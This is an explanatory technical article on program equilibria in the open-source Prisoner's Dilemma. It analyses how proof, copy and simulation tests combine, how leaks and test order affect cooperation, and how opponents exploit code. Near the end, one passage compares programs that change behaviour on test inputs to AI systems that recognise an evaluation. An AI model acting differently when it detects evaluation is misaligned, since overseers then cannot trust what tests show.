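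> 1 − q + 3r.

When A uses the grounded simulation as its last test, it cooperates with a program that always defects only through the ε step, because that program fails the copy and proof tests. With q = 0 and r = ε, the defector's payoff is 1 + 3ε. A program that always cooperates gets 3, so defecting is no better than cooperating only if 1 + 3ε ≤ 3, or ε ≤ 2/3.

An opponent could also cooperate with some probability q between 0 and 1. No sound proof can show that such a program cooperates for certain, so A again reaches the last test, and r = ε + (1 − ε)q. The opponent's payoff becomes 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q. This is linear in q, so either always cooperating or always defecting is at least as good as anything in between, and the exact limit on ε is 2/3, the same limit that Oesterheld gives for εGFB.

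The limit depends on the payoffs. If cooperating gave the other player 1.1 instead of 3, ε could be no more than about 0.09. The limit also takes into account only the opponent's incentives. At ε = 2/3, the player who submits A gets an average of 1/3 against a defector, whereas defecting would have earned 1. Anyone who expects to meet defectors would do better with a much smaller ε.

### Several leaks in one program

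A program may have more than one such leak. A programmer might build A from several randomised tests, each with its own small chance of passing a defector. If A cooperates when any test passes, a defector gets a chance at each of them. Let test i pass a defector with probability εᵢ, independently of the others. All of them reject the defector with probability (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…(1 − εₙ), so the chance that A cooperates is

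> 1 − ∏(1 − εᵢ).

For leaks of 0.3 each, this gives:

| Number of leaks | Chance that A cooperates with a defector | Defector's payoff | Payoff of the player who submits A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 2.53 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.657 | 2.97 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.760 | 3.28 | 0.24 |

With three leaks, the equilibrium still holds, because the defector gets slightly less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating. A fourth leak breaks the equilibrium. Leaks this large are unlikely in practice, and it would take 110 independent leaks of 0.01 to pass the limit of 2/3.

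The formula assumes that the leaks are independent. If all the tests used the same random number, they would leak on the same occasions, and three leaks of 0.3 would give a total of only 0.3. If they always leaked on different occasions, the total would be 0.9. A programmer who needs several ε steps should therefore have them share one random number. When the dependence is unknown, the sum of the leaks is an upper bound on the total.

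### Tests that also miss honest partners

So far, every partner that cooperates with A has passed. Real tests also miss some of them, because a proof is too long or a simulation runs out of time. Let s be the probability that A cooperates with an honest partner, meaning one that always cooperates with A, and f the probability that it cooperates with a defector. The honest partner gets 3s and the defector gets 1 + 3f, so honesty pays at least as well if

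> s − f ≥ 1/3.

When s = 1 and f = ε, this becomes the earlier limit of 2/3. The condition matters for partners who write their own code, since an exact copy always passes the copy test. Duclaux and colleagues study a related setting they call partial transparency, in which a program receives only a belief about its opponent's program.

Suppose A has three independent tests, each with s = 0.8 for honest partners and f = 0.3 for defectors. It could cooperate if any test passes, if all pass, or if at least two pass. The table compares these rules with a single test and repeats the comparison for f = 0.05.

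| Rule | Honest partners who pass | Defectors who pass (f = 0.3) | Difference | Defectors who pass (f = 0.05) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.750 |
| Any of three | 0.992 | 0.657 | 0.335 | 0.143 | 0.849 |
| All three | 0.512 | 0.027 | 0.485 | 0.0001 | 0.512 |
| Two of three | 0.896 | 0.216 | 0.680 | 0.007 | 0.889 |

With f = 0.3, "any" barely meets the condition. It accepts almost every honest partner but also about two thirds of the defectors. "All" rejects nearly every defector but also almost half of the honest partners. Both rules do worse than a single test, while "two of three" does better. With f = 0.05, "any" does much better and comes close to "two of three", which it overtakes when f falls below about 0.034. If the tests are sound, f is 0 and "any" is clearly the best of the three.

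A's own tests are closer to this last case than to the table, and they are far from interchangeable. Only exact copies pass the copy test, so for everyone else a "two of three" rule would require passing both the proof test and the simulation test. A would then lose every partner whose cooperation it can simulate but not prove, even though A has the simulation test in order to cooperate with them.

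The difference s − f also leaves out opponents that cooperate only some of the time. Suppose A runs a randomised opponent three times and cooperates if any run returns "cooperate". This test makes no errors with programs that always cooperate or always defect, so s − f = 1. But an opponent that cooperates with probability 2/3 passes with probability 26/27 and gets about 3.22, more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating. If A requires at least two of the three runs to return "cooperate", the opponent can still get up to about 3.03. Requiring all three removes the incentive to defect some of the time.

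*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* uses a rule of this kind in a trust game. Player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then keep everything or return $4. Player 1's program runs player 2's program twice and sends the money only if player 2's program returns the $4 both times.

Without the second run, player 2 would do best by being unfair some of the time. If player 2's program is fair with probability q, one run gives player 2 an average of q(6 − 4q), which is highest at q = 3/4, where it is $2.25. With two runs the average is q²(6 − 4q), which is highest at q = 1, where player 2 is always fair and gets $2. The two simulations don't set off further simulations here, because player 2's program returns the money without running player 1's.

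### Errors that the opponent can choose

All these figures are calculated as if a test's errors were random, but the opponent has read A's code. A deterministic test gives the same result every time it is run on the same program. A 5% error rate may therefore mean that 5 out of 100 defecting programs always pass and the other 95 never do. A player who wants to exploit A only has to submit one of those 5.

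The player can look for one by running A against candidate programs before the game. If the three tests make unrelated errors at this rate, finding a defector that passes at least one test takes about 7 tries on average, at least two takes 138, and all three takes 8,000. Stricter rules make the search longer, but 8,000 tries are not many for a computer. Once the player finds such a program, f is 1 for that opponent, and no value of s can satisfy the condition.

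Often no search is necessary, because the code shows how to pass. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives the example of NiceProbeSimulator, which, like TitForTatBot, copies what its opponent does against a program that always cooperates. The post's counter-program calls its opponent with an empty input. The unconditional cooperator ignores its input and returns "cooperate", so the counter-program cooperates too and passes the test. NiceProbeSimulator needs a program to run, so the empty input causes an error, and the counter-program responds by defecting, which exploits NiceProbeSimulator every time.

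The ε step is different because A draws its random number during the game, after the opponent has submitted its program. An opponent that knows ε is 0.01 still cannot make that 1% happen more often. The formula for adding up leaks is reliable for such errors if the opponent cannot predict or influence the random numbers. It does not cover errors that depend on the opponent's text, and A can rule those out only with sound tests.

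## Which partners the combined program gains and loses

Sound tests keep A from cooperating with defectors. The player who submits A also wants it to cooperate with programs that would cooperate in return, and other players may have submitted DUPOC, εGFB or another program. How much A gains from having several tests depends on how often programs with a single test already cooperate with each other.

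### Programs with different tests already cooperate

Oesterheld checked whether four programs designed by different researchers cooperate with each other. They are DUPOC, εGFB, CIMCIC and PrudentBot. CIMCIC has to prove only "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates", which is a weaker statement than the one DUPOC has to prove. Oesterheld gave PrudentBot a threshold θ:

```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(PrudentBot) = Cooperate"
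       and PA+1 proves "opponent(DefectBot) = Defect
                        with probability at least θ":
        return Cooperate
    return Defect
```

PrudentBot needs PA+1 to check programs like DUPOC. PA+1 is Peano arithmetic (PA) with one more axiom, which states that PA is consistent. DUPOC defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects, because it searches for a proof that DefectBot cooperates and finds none. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove that DefectBot cooperates, so a proof that the search fails has to assume that PA is consistent, which PA itself cannot prove.

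The original PrudentBot has no threshold, because its inventors considered only deterministic opponents. Oesterheld added one because εGFB cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε.

The result is that if ε is positive and at most 2/3, and θ is at most 1 − ε, then any two of the four programs cooperate and form an equilibrium, and so do two copies of any one of them. With ε = 0.01, for example, θ can be as high as 0.99. (One proposition in Oesterheld's note puts the boundary case θ = 1 − ε on the defecting side, but its proof and the main theorem have the programs cooperating there.)

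The proof for DUPOC against εGFB is short. Let Q be the statement "εGFB cooperates with DUPOC".

1. If PA proves Q, then DUPOC cooperates with εGFB. This follows from DUPOC's code.
2. If DUPOC cooperates with εGFB, then Q is true. This follows from εGFB's code, because εGFB either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC's action, which is also "cooperate".
3. Together, these give □Q → Q, and PA can prove both steps. By Löb's theorem, PA proves Q.
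4. DUPOC finds the proof and cooperates, so εGFB cooperates too, whichever branch it takes.

PA has no built-in notion of chance, so Oesterheld treats εGFB as a deterministic program that also reads a string of random bits. If it cooperates immediately whenever the first n bits are all 0, then ε = 2⁻ⁿ, and step 2 only has to cover strings that start with n zeros and strings that don't. The proof never uses the fact that ε is positive, so DUPOC also cooperates with the plain simulator (ε = 0), even though two plain simulators loop forever when they play each other.

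CIMCIC against εGFB is even easier because it doesn't need Löb's theorem. Step 2, with CIMCIC in place of DUPOC, is the statement that CIMCIC has to prove. PrudentBot's pairings with DUPOC, CIMCIC and itself use the Löb argument again, after a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

CwC is the exception. It defects against all four programs, and they defect against it in return, apart from εGFB's small chance of cooperating.

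### Near-copies and the proof test

Given these results, A's extra tests have less to add than one might expect. The copy test adds only one partner, A itself.

The proof test adds near-copies of A as partners, such as A with an extra comment or renamed variables. The Löb argument for two separately written versions of DUPOC covers these near-copies, because it requires only that each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.

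The two versions can use different proof systems, as long as both can prove everything in some common system strong enough for the argument. Barasz and colleagues mention a case in which one program uses PA+1 and the other uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, and the two still cooperate. However, the program with the false axiom is not safe. An opponent that cooperates only if PA proves a contradiction will in fact defect, but the false axiom implies that the opponent cooperates.

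### A found proof must be enough

Critch turned the condition in the argument for near-copies into a general criterion, called G-fairness. A program with limit k is G-fair if the proof system can prove the following about it:

> The program cooperates with the opponent if there is a proof, at most k + G(length of the opponent's code) characters long, that the opponent cooperates with the program.

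G is an increasing function that allows longer proofs for longer opponents. Critch proved that, under some conditions on proof length, any two G-fair programs cooperate once both their limits exceed some threshold.

This suits a program that cooperates if any test passes. Adding a test with "or" gives the program another reason to cooperate, and finding a proof is still enough for it to cooperate, as long as the other tests finish.

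A veto placed first can stop the program from being G-fair, because the program may defect even when it could prove that its opponent cooperates. PrudentBot, for example, isn't G-fair, because it also needs a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. A program with such a veto may still cooperate with many fair programs, but Critch's theorem no longer guarantees this. Each pairing needs its own argument that the veto doesn't apply, and the proof system must be able to carry out that argument.

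Fairness is separate from safety. A program that always cooperates is G-fair. It is less obvious whether CUPOD is, because the criterion requires the proof system itself to prove that if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates with CUPOD, then CUPOD cooperates. This implication holds if the system is consistent, since there is then no proof that the opponent defects. But the system that Duclaux and colleagues use cannot prove the implication for every k. If it could, the Löb argument would make CUPOD and DUPOC both cooperate when their shared limit is large, but DUPOC defects while CUPOD cooperates.

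In the earlier pseudocode, A searches for proofs of at most k characters whatever the opponent, so it lacks the allowance G. The allowance matters when the two programs have different limits. A proof about an opponent has to include the opponent's limit, and if that limit is very large, its digits may not fit within k characters. The opponent's code has to contain the same digits, so an allowance based on the code's length covers them.

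How large G must be depends on E(n), the maximum number of characters the proof system needs to verify a proof of n characters. Critch's theorem needs a function f(k) that grows more slowly than k but faster than E(c log k) for every constant c, and requires G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ), with logarithms to base 2. Critch expects that E can be roughly linear in practice. If so, f(k) = (log k)² is large enough, and G(ℓ) must exceed 6ℓ². For an opponent with 1,000 characters of code, A's proof search would have to extend more than 6 million characters beyond k.

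Duclaux and colleagues proved a bound on E for their system instead of assuming one. Their bound is a polynomial of degree 16, so G(ℓ) has to grow faster than ℓ¹⁶, which is 10⁴⁸ for the same opponent. The actual proofs may be far shorter, since these figures are only what the theorem requires for its guarantee. But the guarantee can't be expected to cover a search that a real computer could finish by trying every string.

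### Partners that A can run but not understand

DUPOC cooperates only with programs whose cooperation it can verify. Critch and colleagues see this as an advantage because it rewards players for writing programs that others can understand rather than "spaghetti code". Adding a simulation test weakens this incentive, because the combined program can cooperate with a tangled program as long as it can run that program to the end.

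The simulation test is most useful against opponents that cooperate only if A does. Suppose Y works like DUPOC and has a limit K much larger than k, but its code is so complicated that A cannot prove anything about it within k characters. Without a simulation test, A defects because its proof search fails. Y never cooperates with a defector, so both players get 1.

With the simulation test, both get 3. The argument follows Oesterheld's proof for DUPOC and εGFB, with A as the simulator. Let P be "A cooperates with Y". If P has a proof of at most K characters, Y finds it and cooperates. A then cooperates too, because its simulation of Y returns "cooperate" even if its own proof search has failed. So P holds whenever it has such a proof, and by the bounded version of Löb's theorem, P has a proof that Y can find if K is large enough. A doesn't have to prove anything itself, but the time limit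 T must allow for Y's entire proof search, which may take a very long time.

For opponents that run A and copy its action, A could use CIMCIC's test instead. The statement "if A cooperates, the opponent cooperates" follows directly from such an opponent's code. Proving it doesn't require Löb's theorem, so a smaller limit may be enough. The proof still has to work through the opponent's code, though, so the test might still fail for an opponent that copies A in a very roundabout way.

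### When a new partner is worth having

Suppose a programmer adds a sound test to A, and it passes on an opponent Y that A used to defect against. A now gets 3 points. If Y used to defect against A, A got 1 before, so it gains 2 points. But if Y cooperated even though A defected, A got 4 before, so it loses 1. An extra sound test therefore raises A's score against a given opponent only if that opponent's action depends on A's.

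| Y's action before the new test | Y's action after it | A's payoff before | A's payoff after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect (A also defects) | Cooperate | 1 | 3 |
| Cooperate (A defects) | Cooperate | 4 | 3 |
| Cooperate (A also cooperates) | Defect | 3 | 1 |

If A meets only the kinds of opponents in the top two rows, the test is worth adding when more than a third of them are in the top row. The bottom row describes a partner that A loses because of the change.

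The simplest opponent in the middle row is CooperateBot, which always cooperates. DUPOC cooperates with it and gets 3 when it could have got 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a real flaw, and they designed PrudentBot to defect against CooperateBot. To answer the worry that this is unkind, they compare CooperateBot to a cold virus. The virus could mutate into something worse but almost certainly won't, so it is technically "cooperating" with its host in a Prisoner's Dilemma, yet nobody thinks the host should return the favour by infecting friends. They add that it would be different if the virus could predict what its host was going to do. Critch and colleagues give another reason to be interested in PrudentBot, which is that it might drive CooperateBots out of a population of programs and so make it harder for DefectBots to survive.

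Harder cases arise when a program's cooperation is unconditional but difficult to prove. Duclaux and colleagues describe CupodTrollBot, which defects only against CUPOD's exact text. It recognises CUPOD by searching for a proof that its opponent's text matches CUPOD's, using the same limit k as its opponent. This search fails against DUPOC, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. But to verify this, DUPOC needs a proof of at most k characters that CupodTrollBot's search finds nothing, and nobody knows whether such a proof exists.

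If the proof doesn't exist, DUPOC defects and gets 4. A also fails to find a proof, but it then runs CupodTrollBot, sees that it cooperates, and cooperates too, which gets it 3. A therefore scores one point less because of the simulation test, even though the test correctly identified a cooperator.

DBot, another program in the same library, cooperates with an opponent if and only if that opponent defects against DefectBot. A defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with A whether or not A cooperates in return.

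Adding more tests of whether the opponent cooperates with A won't solve this. Barasz and colleagues studied idealised programs whose choice depends only on what PA proves about the opponent's action towards them. They proved that such a program also cooperates with CooperateBot if PA proves that it cooperates with DUPOC. This is because PA can then also prove that DUPOC cooperates in return, so the program can't distinguish DUPOC from CooperateBot. To tell them apart, a program has to test how the opponent treats a third program, as PrudentBot does with DefectBot.

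### How an added test can lose a partner

Opponents read A's code, so a new test can change how they act. Some losses are unavoidable. A program that cooperates only with one exact version of A will defect after any edit, even one that adds only a comment. (The reverse also happens. Duclaux and colleagues' DupocTrollBot defects only against DUPOC's exact text, so adding any clause to DUPOC wins its cooperation.)

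The problem remains even with partners that respond only to behaviour. Barasz and colleagues point out that if two modal agents X and Y ever act differently against some modal agent, then there is a modal agent that cooperates with X and defects against Y. So if adding a proof test to a modal agent changes what it does against any other modal agent, at least one modal agent will cooperate with the old version and defect against the new one.

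Most of these opponents are contrived, and Barasz and colleagues do not expect them to arise naturally. But A can also lose PrudentBot as a partner, and there is a sensible reason for PrudentBot's behavior.

The way A's simulation test is grounded affects whether A and PrudentBot cooperate. If the test has a time limit and no ε step, A always defects against DefectBot, PA+1 can prove this, and A and PrudentBot cooperate in the idealised setting. If the programmer adds an ε step, A cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, and PrudentBot defects against A whenever θ is greater than 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01 and θ = 0.995, A's average payoff falls from 3 to 0.99 and PrudentBot's falls from 3 to 1.03, because PrudentBot defects and A cooperates only 1% of the time.

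Lowering θ to 0.99 would restore cooperation, but the other player sets θ. A PrudentBot that requires certainty defects against a grounded A no matter how small ε is.

A can lose PrudentBot as a partner if a programmer adds a second proof test that uses PA+1, even though that test is sound and accepts every opponent that the PA test accepts. Call the new program A⁺, and suppose again that there are no limits on proof length. PrudentBot cooperates with A⁺ only if PA+1 proves that A⁺ defects against DefectBot. Such a proof must show that A⁺'s search in PA+1 for a proof that DefectBot cooperates finds nothing, which amounts to proving that PA+1 is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA+1 cannot prove this unless it is inconsistent. PrudentBot therefore defects, A⁺ defects as well, and both get 1 instead of 3.

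The stronger test does gain other partners. Barasz and colleagues define a family of programs called WaitFairBots. The simplest, W, is the variant of DUPOC described earlier that also requires PA to be consistent. DUPOC defects against W because PA cannot prove that W cooperates, which is also why W defects against its own copy.

A⁺ and W cooperate with each other. Suppose that PA proves "A⁺ cooperates with W". Then PA+1 can verify that proof and has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it proves that W cooperates with A⁺. A⁺ finds this proof and cooperates. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove that A⁺ cooperates with W. The PA+1 test therefore gains W as a partner and loses PrudentBot.

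PrudentBot could regain A⁺ as a partner if its DefectBot check used PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent. Barasz and colleagues note that using a much stronger system for this check gives PrudentBot more partners without making it less safe. Adding stronger systems to A could also let it cooperate with slower WaitFairBots, but never with all of them, because any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate with any sufficiently slow WaitFairBot.

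With limits on proof length, even A's original proof test might lose PrudentBot as a partner. Barasz and colleagues expected bounded versions of their programs to behave the same way if the parameters were right. Critch and colleagues were less sure, and listed the existence of a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues have since built one that uses the same limit k for both of its searches. It defects against CooperateBot, as it should. Whether it cooperates with DUPOC, CIMCIC or its own copy depends on whether a proof of at most k characters can show that a search with limit k fails. DUPOC's game with CupodTrollBot depends on the same question. Oesterheld's result for PrudentBot therefore does not yet carry over to programs that all have the same limit.

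If A has only the copy test and a time-limited simulation, the bounded PrudentBot can easily prove that A defects against DefectBot, because the whole run takes only a few steps. By the argument used for Y, PrudentBot and A then cooperate if k is large enough and A gives its simulation enough time. If the programmer adds a proof test with limit k, PrudentBot also has to prove that A's search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails. If no such proof fits into k characters, PrudentBot defects, and both players get 1 instead of 3.

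A much larger limit for PrudentBot's second search could replace PA+1. But the obvious way to prove that A's search fails is to go through every string of up to k characters, so the proof's length grows exponentially with k. A's programmer could shorten the proof by choosing a small k, but A needs a large k to cooperate with near-copies.

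## Test order when every pass means cooperation

A can run its three tests in six different orders, and in each order it cooperates if at least one test passes. The order therefore affects only speed, as long as every test finishes and the opponent doesn't react to how long A takes or how hard A is to analyse.

### What reordering leaves unchanged

Most programming languages evaluate "x or y" from left to right and skip y if x is true. Programmers call this short-circuit evaluation, and *Propositional logic with short-circuit evaluation* (Bergstra, Ponse and Staudt, 2018) identifies which laws of ordinary logic it obeys. "x or y" and "y or x" always give the same answer if each test returns true or false and running one test cannot change the result of another. The order can still affect which tests run. For example, "x or true" runs x, but "true or x" does not.

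The second condition is easy to break by accident. Suppose A's tests share a budget of 1,000,000 steps, the proof search uses 900,000 before it fails, and the simulation needs 200,000 to return "cooperate". If the simulation runs first, A cooperates. If the proof search runs first, only 100,000 steps remain for the simulation, and A defects. Giving each test its own step limit prevents this.

Reordering the tests also changes A's text. Opponents that compare source code may react to this, as they may to any edit. If two players choose different orders, their programs fail each other's copy test, and cooperation depends on the other two tests.

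### The fastest order

The order of the tests affects A's running time only when the opponent passes at least one, because A can then skip the tests after it. If the opponent passes none, A runs all three whatever the order.

Suppose test 1 takes time c₁ and passes with probability p₁, and test 2 takes c₂ and passes with probability p₂, independently of test 1. Running test 1 first takes c₁ + (1 − p₁)c₂ on average, and running test 2 first takes c₂ + (1 − p₂)c₁. The first is smaller when c₁/p₁ < c₂/p₂. The same rule works for any number of independent tests, as Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, reports in a review of this kind of problem: divide each test's cost by its chance of passing, and start with the lowest result. With some invented figures for A:

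| Test | Time | Chance of passing | Time ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 ms | 5% | 20 ms |
| Simulation | 100 ms | 50% | 200 ms |
| Proof | 10,000 ms | 40% | 25,000 ms |

In this order A needs 4.8 seconds on average. Swapping the last two tests raises the average to 9.6 seconds.

A's tests depend on each other, though. A deterministic program that provably cooperates also returns "cooperate" when A runs it, unless time runs out. So if the simulation fails, the proof search is much less likely to succeed than the table suggests, and it mainly helps with opponents that were too slow to simulate. Ünlüyurt notes that finding the fastest order for dependent tests is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of tests grows. With three tests, a programmer can compare all six orders.

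### A test that may never finish

Here is a version of A, without the proof test, that starts with an unlimited simulation:

```
S(opponent):
    if running opponent(S) returns Cooperate:    # no time limit
        return Cooperate
    if opponent's source = S's source:
        return Cooperate
    return Defect
```

When S meets its copy, their simulations of each other never end, so neither program reaches the copy test. If the copy test ran first, both programs would cooperate immediately.

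The payoffs when programs run forever depend on the rules of the game. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* leaves them undefined. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, gives a player 0 if its program never halts and otherwise multiplies its payoff by δᵗ, where t is the number of steps the program took and δ is slightly less than 1. His equilibrium program compares the texts first and simulates only opponents that are not copies, to choose the action that hurts them most. If it simulated first, two copies would simulate each other forever and get 0 each instead of almost 3.

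Fortnow's discount also penalizes slow tests. The paper suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹². At that rate, the 3 points for mutual cooperation shrink to 1 after about 1.1 trillion steps, and a program that defects immediately gets almost 1. Suppose A's proof search goes through every string in an alphabet of 50 symbols and needs only one step per string. It can cover all strings of up to 7 characters in about 0.8 trillion steps, but strings of 8 characters take another 39 trillion. An exhaustive search long enough to find a useful proof would leave A with far less than immediate defection would, even if both programs then cooperated.

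A can alternate between the tests, taking one step of each in turn, instead of running them one after another. It cooperates as soon as any test passes and abandons the rest. Computer scientists call this operation "parallel or". *Full abstraction and universality* (2002), a set of University of Edinburgh lecture notes, defines the result as true if either input is true, even if the other never finishes, and false if both inputs are false. Otherwise there is no result.

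According to the notes, a small theoretical language called PCF cannot express this operation because a PCF program must finish evaluating one input before it can do anything else. S has the same problem if it calls the opponent as an ordinary function. To alternate, it needs an interpreter that runs the opponent's code one step at a time.

When S interleaves its tests, it cooperates with its copy. If the copy test passes after 1,000 steps, for example, the simulation has also run for about 1,000 steps by then, and S drops it. With three tests, A takes about three times as long as the fastest passing test would take alone, plus the overhead of switching between tests. It doesn't matter which test takes the first step.

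Interleaving does not help A defect, however. If the copy and proof tests have failed and the simulation is still running, A cannot determine whether the simulation would eventually pass. An opponent that loops forever would keep A running forever, so A still needs a time limit on the simulation.

### Opponents with a deadline

Even if all of A's tests finish, they may finish too late for the opponent. BudgetBot, the program with a one-second limit from *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, is an example:

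```
BudgetBot(opponent):
    run opponent(BudgetBot) for at most 1 second
    if it returned an action:
        return that action
    return Defect
```

Suppose A uses a grounded simulation with ε = 0.1. In the first of two orders, A runs the simulation straight after the copy test. Only A's ε step can end the chain of simulations, which averages 10 calls to A. If each call takes 20 milliseconds, 50 calls fit within BudgetBot's one-second limit, and the chain exceeds 50 calls with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. BudgetBot therefore cooperates in about 99.5% of games, and both players average about 2.99.

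In the second order, a long proof search comes before the simulation. The search fails because BudgetBot's action depends on a clock, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove how fast a particular computer will run. Every call to A in the chain repeats the failed search before it reaches the ε step, so fewer calls fit into one second.

| Time for the failed proof search | Calls to A that fit into 1 second | Chance that BudgetBot gets an answer |
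|---|---|---|
| None (simulation first) | 50 | 99.5% |
| 80 ms | 10 | 65% |
| 180 ms | 5 | 41% |
| 480 ms | 2 | 19% |
| 1 second or more | 0 | 0% |

In the bottom row, BudgetBot always defects. A still cooperates 10% of the time because of its ε step, so A averages 0.9 and BudgetBot 1.3. The two versions of A contain the same tests, but A scores about two points less per game when the proof search comes first.

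The first order works only with a grounded simulation, because with time limits alone both programs would defect.

A BudgetBot that counted steps instead of seconds could also cooperate with a deterministic A that searches for a proof first, if A's whole proof search provably fits into BudgetBot's limit. If A found a proof that BudgetBot cooperates, A would cooperate in time, and BudgetBot would copy that action. So if "BudgetBot cooperates" is provable, it is true, and Löb's theorem applies as it does for two copies of DUPOC, provided that the resulting proof is short enough for A's search to find.

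According to the post, any program that has to reach a conclusion about its opponent with limited resources can fail to do so, whatever method it uses. Organisers can also impose a deadline, as in a tournament Filan entered, which disqualified programs that ran for too long. Under such a rule, a slow test early in the order can make A lose the game against opponents that a later test would have accepted quickly.

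### Opponents that have to prove something about A

DUPOC doesn't run A, so A's speed doesn't affect it directly. But it cooperates only if it can prove that A does, and the order of A's tests might make that harder to prove. Suppose that A's simulation test comes last and would pass. It may look as though DUPOC has to prove that the copy test and the proof test failed, since A reaches the simulation only in that case. A shorter argument is enough:

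1. The copy test and the proof test both finish.
2. If either of them passes, A cooperates.
3. If neither passes, A runs the simulation, which passes, so A cooperates.

The argument covers both possibilities, so it doesn't require proving which one holds. That avoids having to prove that a search finds nothing, which can be very difficult. The argument works only because every pass leads to the same action.

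Proving that the earlier tests finish is much easier. The search function in Critch and colleagues' paper always stops, because only finitely many strings fit within the limit. A proof of this can show once that the search stops for every limit k and then insert the actual k, so it doesn't have to go through the strings one by one. Critch calculates that if the general proof has N characters, the proof for a particular k needs about 2N + log k characters, plus a constant. For N = 5,000 and k = 10¹², this comes to little more than 10,000 characters, because k takes only about 40 binary digits. The same method works for a simulation with a fixed step limit.

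Two players can therefore choose different orders and still cooperate. Suppose A₁ puts the proof test before a time-limited simulation and A₂ does the reverse. If A₂ can find a proof that A₁ cooperates, then A₂ cooperates, either because its simulation has already passed or because it goes on to find the proof. The corresponding statement holds for A₁. The Löb argument needs only these two statements, so A₁ and A₂ cooperate if their proof limits are large enough.

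This argument would fail if an unlimited simulation ran before the proof test, because the opponent could no longer assume that A reaches the proof test. Interleaving the tests fixes this. A then cooperates if any test passes, even if the others run forever, so nobody has to prove that the others finish.

If a completed simulation shows that a deterministic opponent defects, no sound proof can show that it cooperates, so A could save time by skipping the proof search and defecting immediately. This never changes A's action against such an opponent. But the simulation can now lead to defection as well as cooperation, so an opponent trying to prove that A cooperates also has to rule out that the simulation returned "defect". An opponent that can't rule this out may not cooperate with A.

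### A reasonable order

The copy test should come first because it takes almost no time, always finishes, and prevents the loop between exact copies. The other tests should run from fastest to slowest, to reduce the average running time and to give opponents with short time limits an answer.

A test's running time depends on its limits as much as on its type. Filan suggested using a proof if there is one and simulating otherwise, which puts the whole proof search before the simulation. A can instead split the proof test. It can check a few stored proofs right after the copy test. This check is quick, and it is enough for the near-copies that the stored proofs fit. A grounded simulation with a short time limit can come next, followed by the long proof search and, optionally, a longer simulation.

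This order has two drawbacks. The short simulation wastes time on partners that are slow to run but easy to reason about. It also needs a fairly large ε to finish quickly, which makes A cooperate with defectors more often. At ε = 0.01, BudgetBot would get an answer in time in only about 40% of games. Moving the ε step elsewhere in the order doesn't reduce cooperation with defectors, because a defector fails all the other tests and reaches the step anyway.

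If A can establish an impatient opponent's cooperation only through the long search, changing the order of the tests doesn't help. The opponent gives up before A finishes, so A needs a faster test to keep it as a partner.

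## Priority when one test says cooperate and another says defect

As long as every passed test leads to cooperation, the order of the tests mostly affects how long A takes. A programmer may also want tests that lead to defection when they pass, such as a search for a proof that the opponent defects. A then needs a rule for when both kinds of test pass. The simplest rule is a priority order, in which A runs its tests in sequence and acts on the first one that passes.

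### When two verdicts can conflict

A defection test is sound if it passes only when the opponent defects against the whole program. A deterministic opponent takes only one action, so a sound cooperation test and a sound defection test cannot both pass.

Some apparent conflicts come from treating a failed test as a finding that the opponent defects. A failed copy test shows only that two texts differ. Duclaux and colleagues similarly distinguish finding no proof of a statement within k characters from finding a proof that the statement is false. So if A finds no proof that the opponent cooperates, this does not show that the opponent defects. A simulation shows defection only if it finishes and returns "defect", not if it runs out of time.

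An unsound test can cause a real conflict. The program B from earlier calls DUPOC(opponent), which returns "cooperate" when the opponent is OnlyDUPOC. If B also simulated OnlyDUPOC(B), the simulation would return "defect". The simulation should take priority, because the call to DUPOC shows how OnlyDUPOC treats DUPOC rather than B.

When an opponent randomises, two tests can conflict even though both are right. Critch and colleagues describe PDUPOC, a randomised version of DUPOC. It searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. For q = 0.9 and a large proof limit, two copies both cooperate at least 80% of the time, or 81% if their random numbers are independent. A proof test can correctly establish that such an opponent cooperates with probability at least 0.9, while one simulation in ten returns "defect".

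The priority order then affects the opponent's incentives. Suppose that A always cooperates once it has this proof. An opponent that defects 10% of the time gets 0.1 + 3 = 3.1 on average, which is more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating. If a simulated "defect" takes priority over the proof, A cooperates only 90% of the time, and the opponent's average falls to 2.8. (A rule that counts votes among several noisy runs is another way to deal with this.)

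An opponent may also behave differently when A tests it. Duclaux and colleagues note that if a player sees only how a program behaves on certain test inputs, the program's author can change what it does on all other inputs undetected. They compare this to AI systems that can recognise an evaluation. They also prove that if both players can always make such undetectable changes, the only outcomes of pure program equilibria are the pure equilibria of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. So if the opponent can tell a trial run from the game, the trial run is weak evidence, and a proof about the code as it runs in the game should override it.

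With sound tests and deterministic opponents, none of these conflicts can occur, but the order of two proof searches still matters because some opponents have to prove what the program does. Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot prove that the two searches never both succeed, because that would require proving PA's own consistency, which is the claim that PA never proves both a statement and its negation.

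### Working out a match level by level

Barasz and colleagues proved that when two modal agents meet, their definitions determine both actions uniquely. To find these actions, they used a standard tool of modal logic called Kripke semantics. For programs like the ones here, it comes down to filling in a table with levels 0, 1, 2 and so on:

1. At level n, "PA proves P" counts as true if P is true at every lower level.
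2. Each program's action at level n follows from its code.
3. The programs' real actions are the ones that no longer change as n increases.

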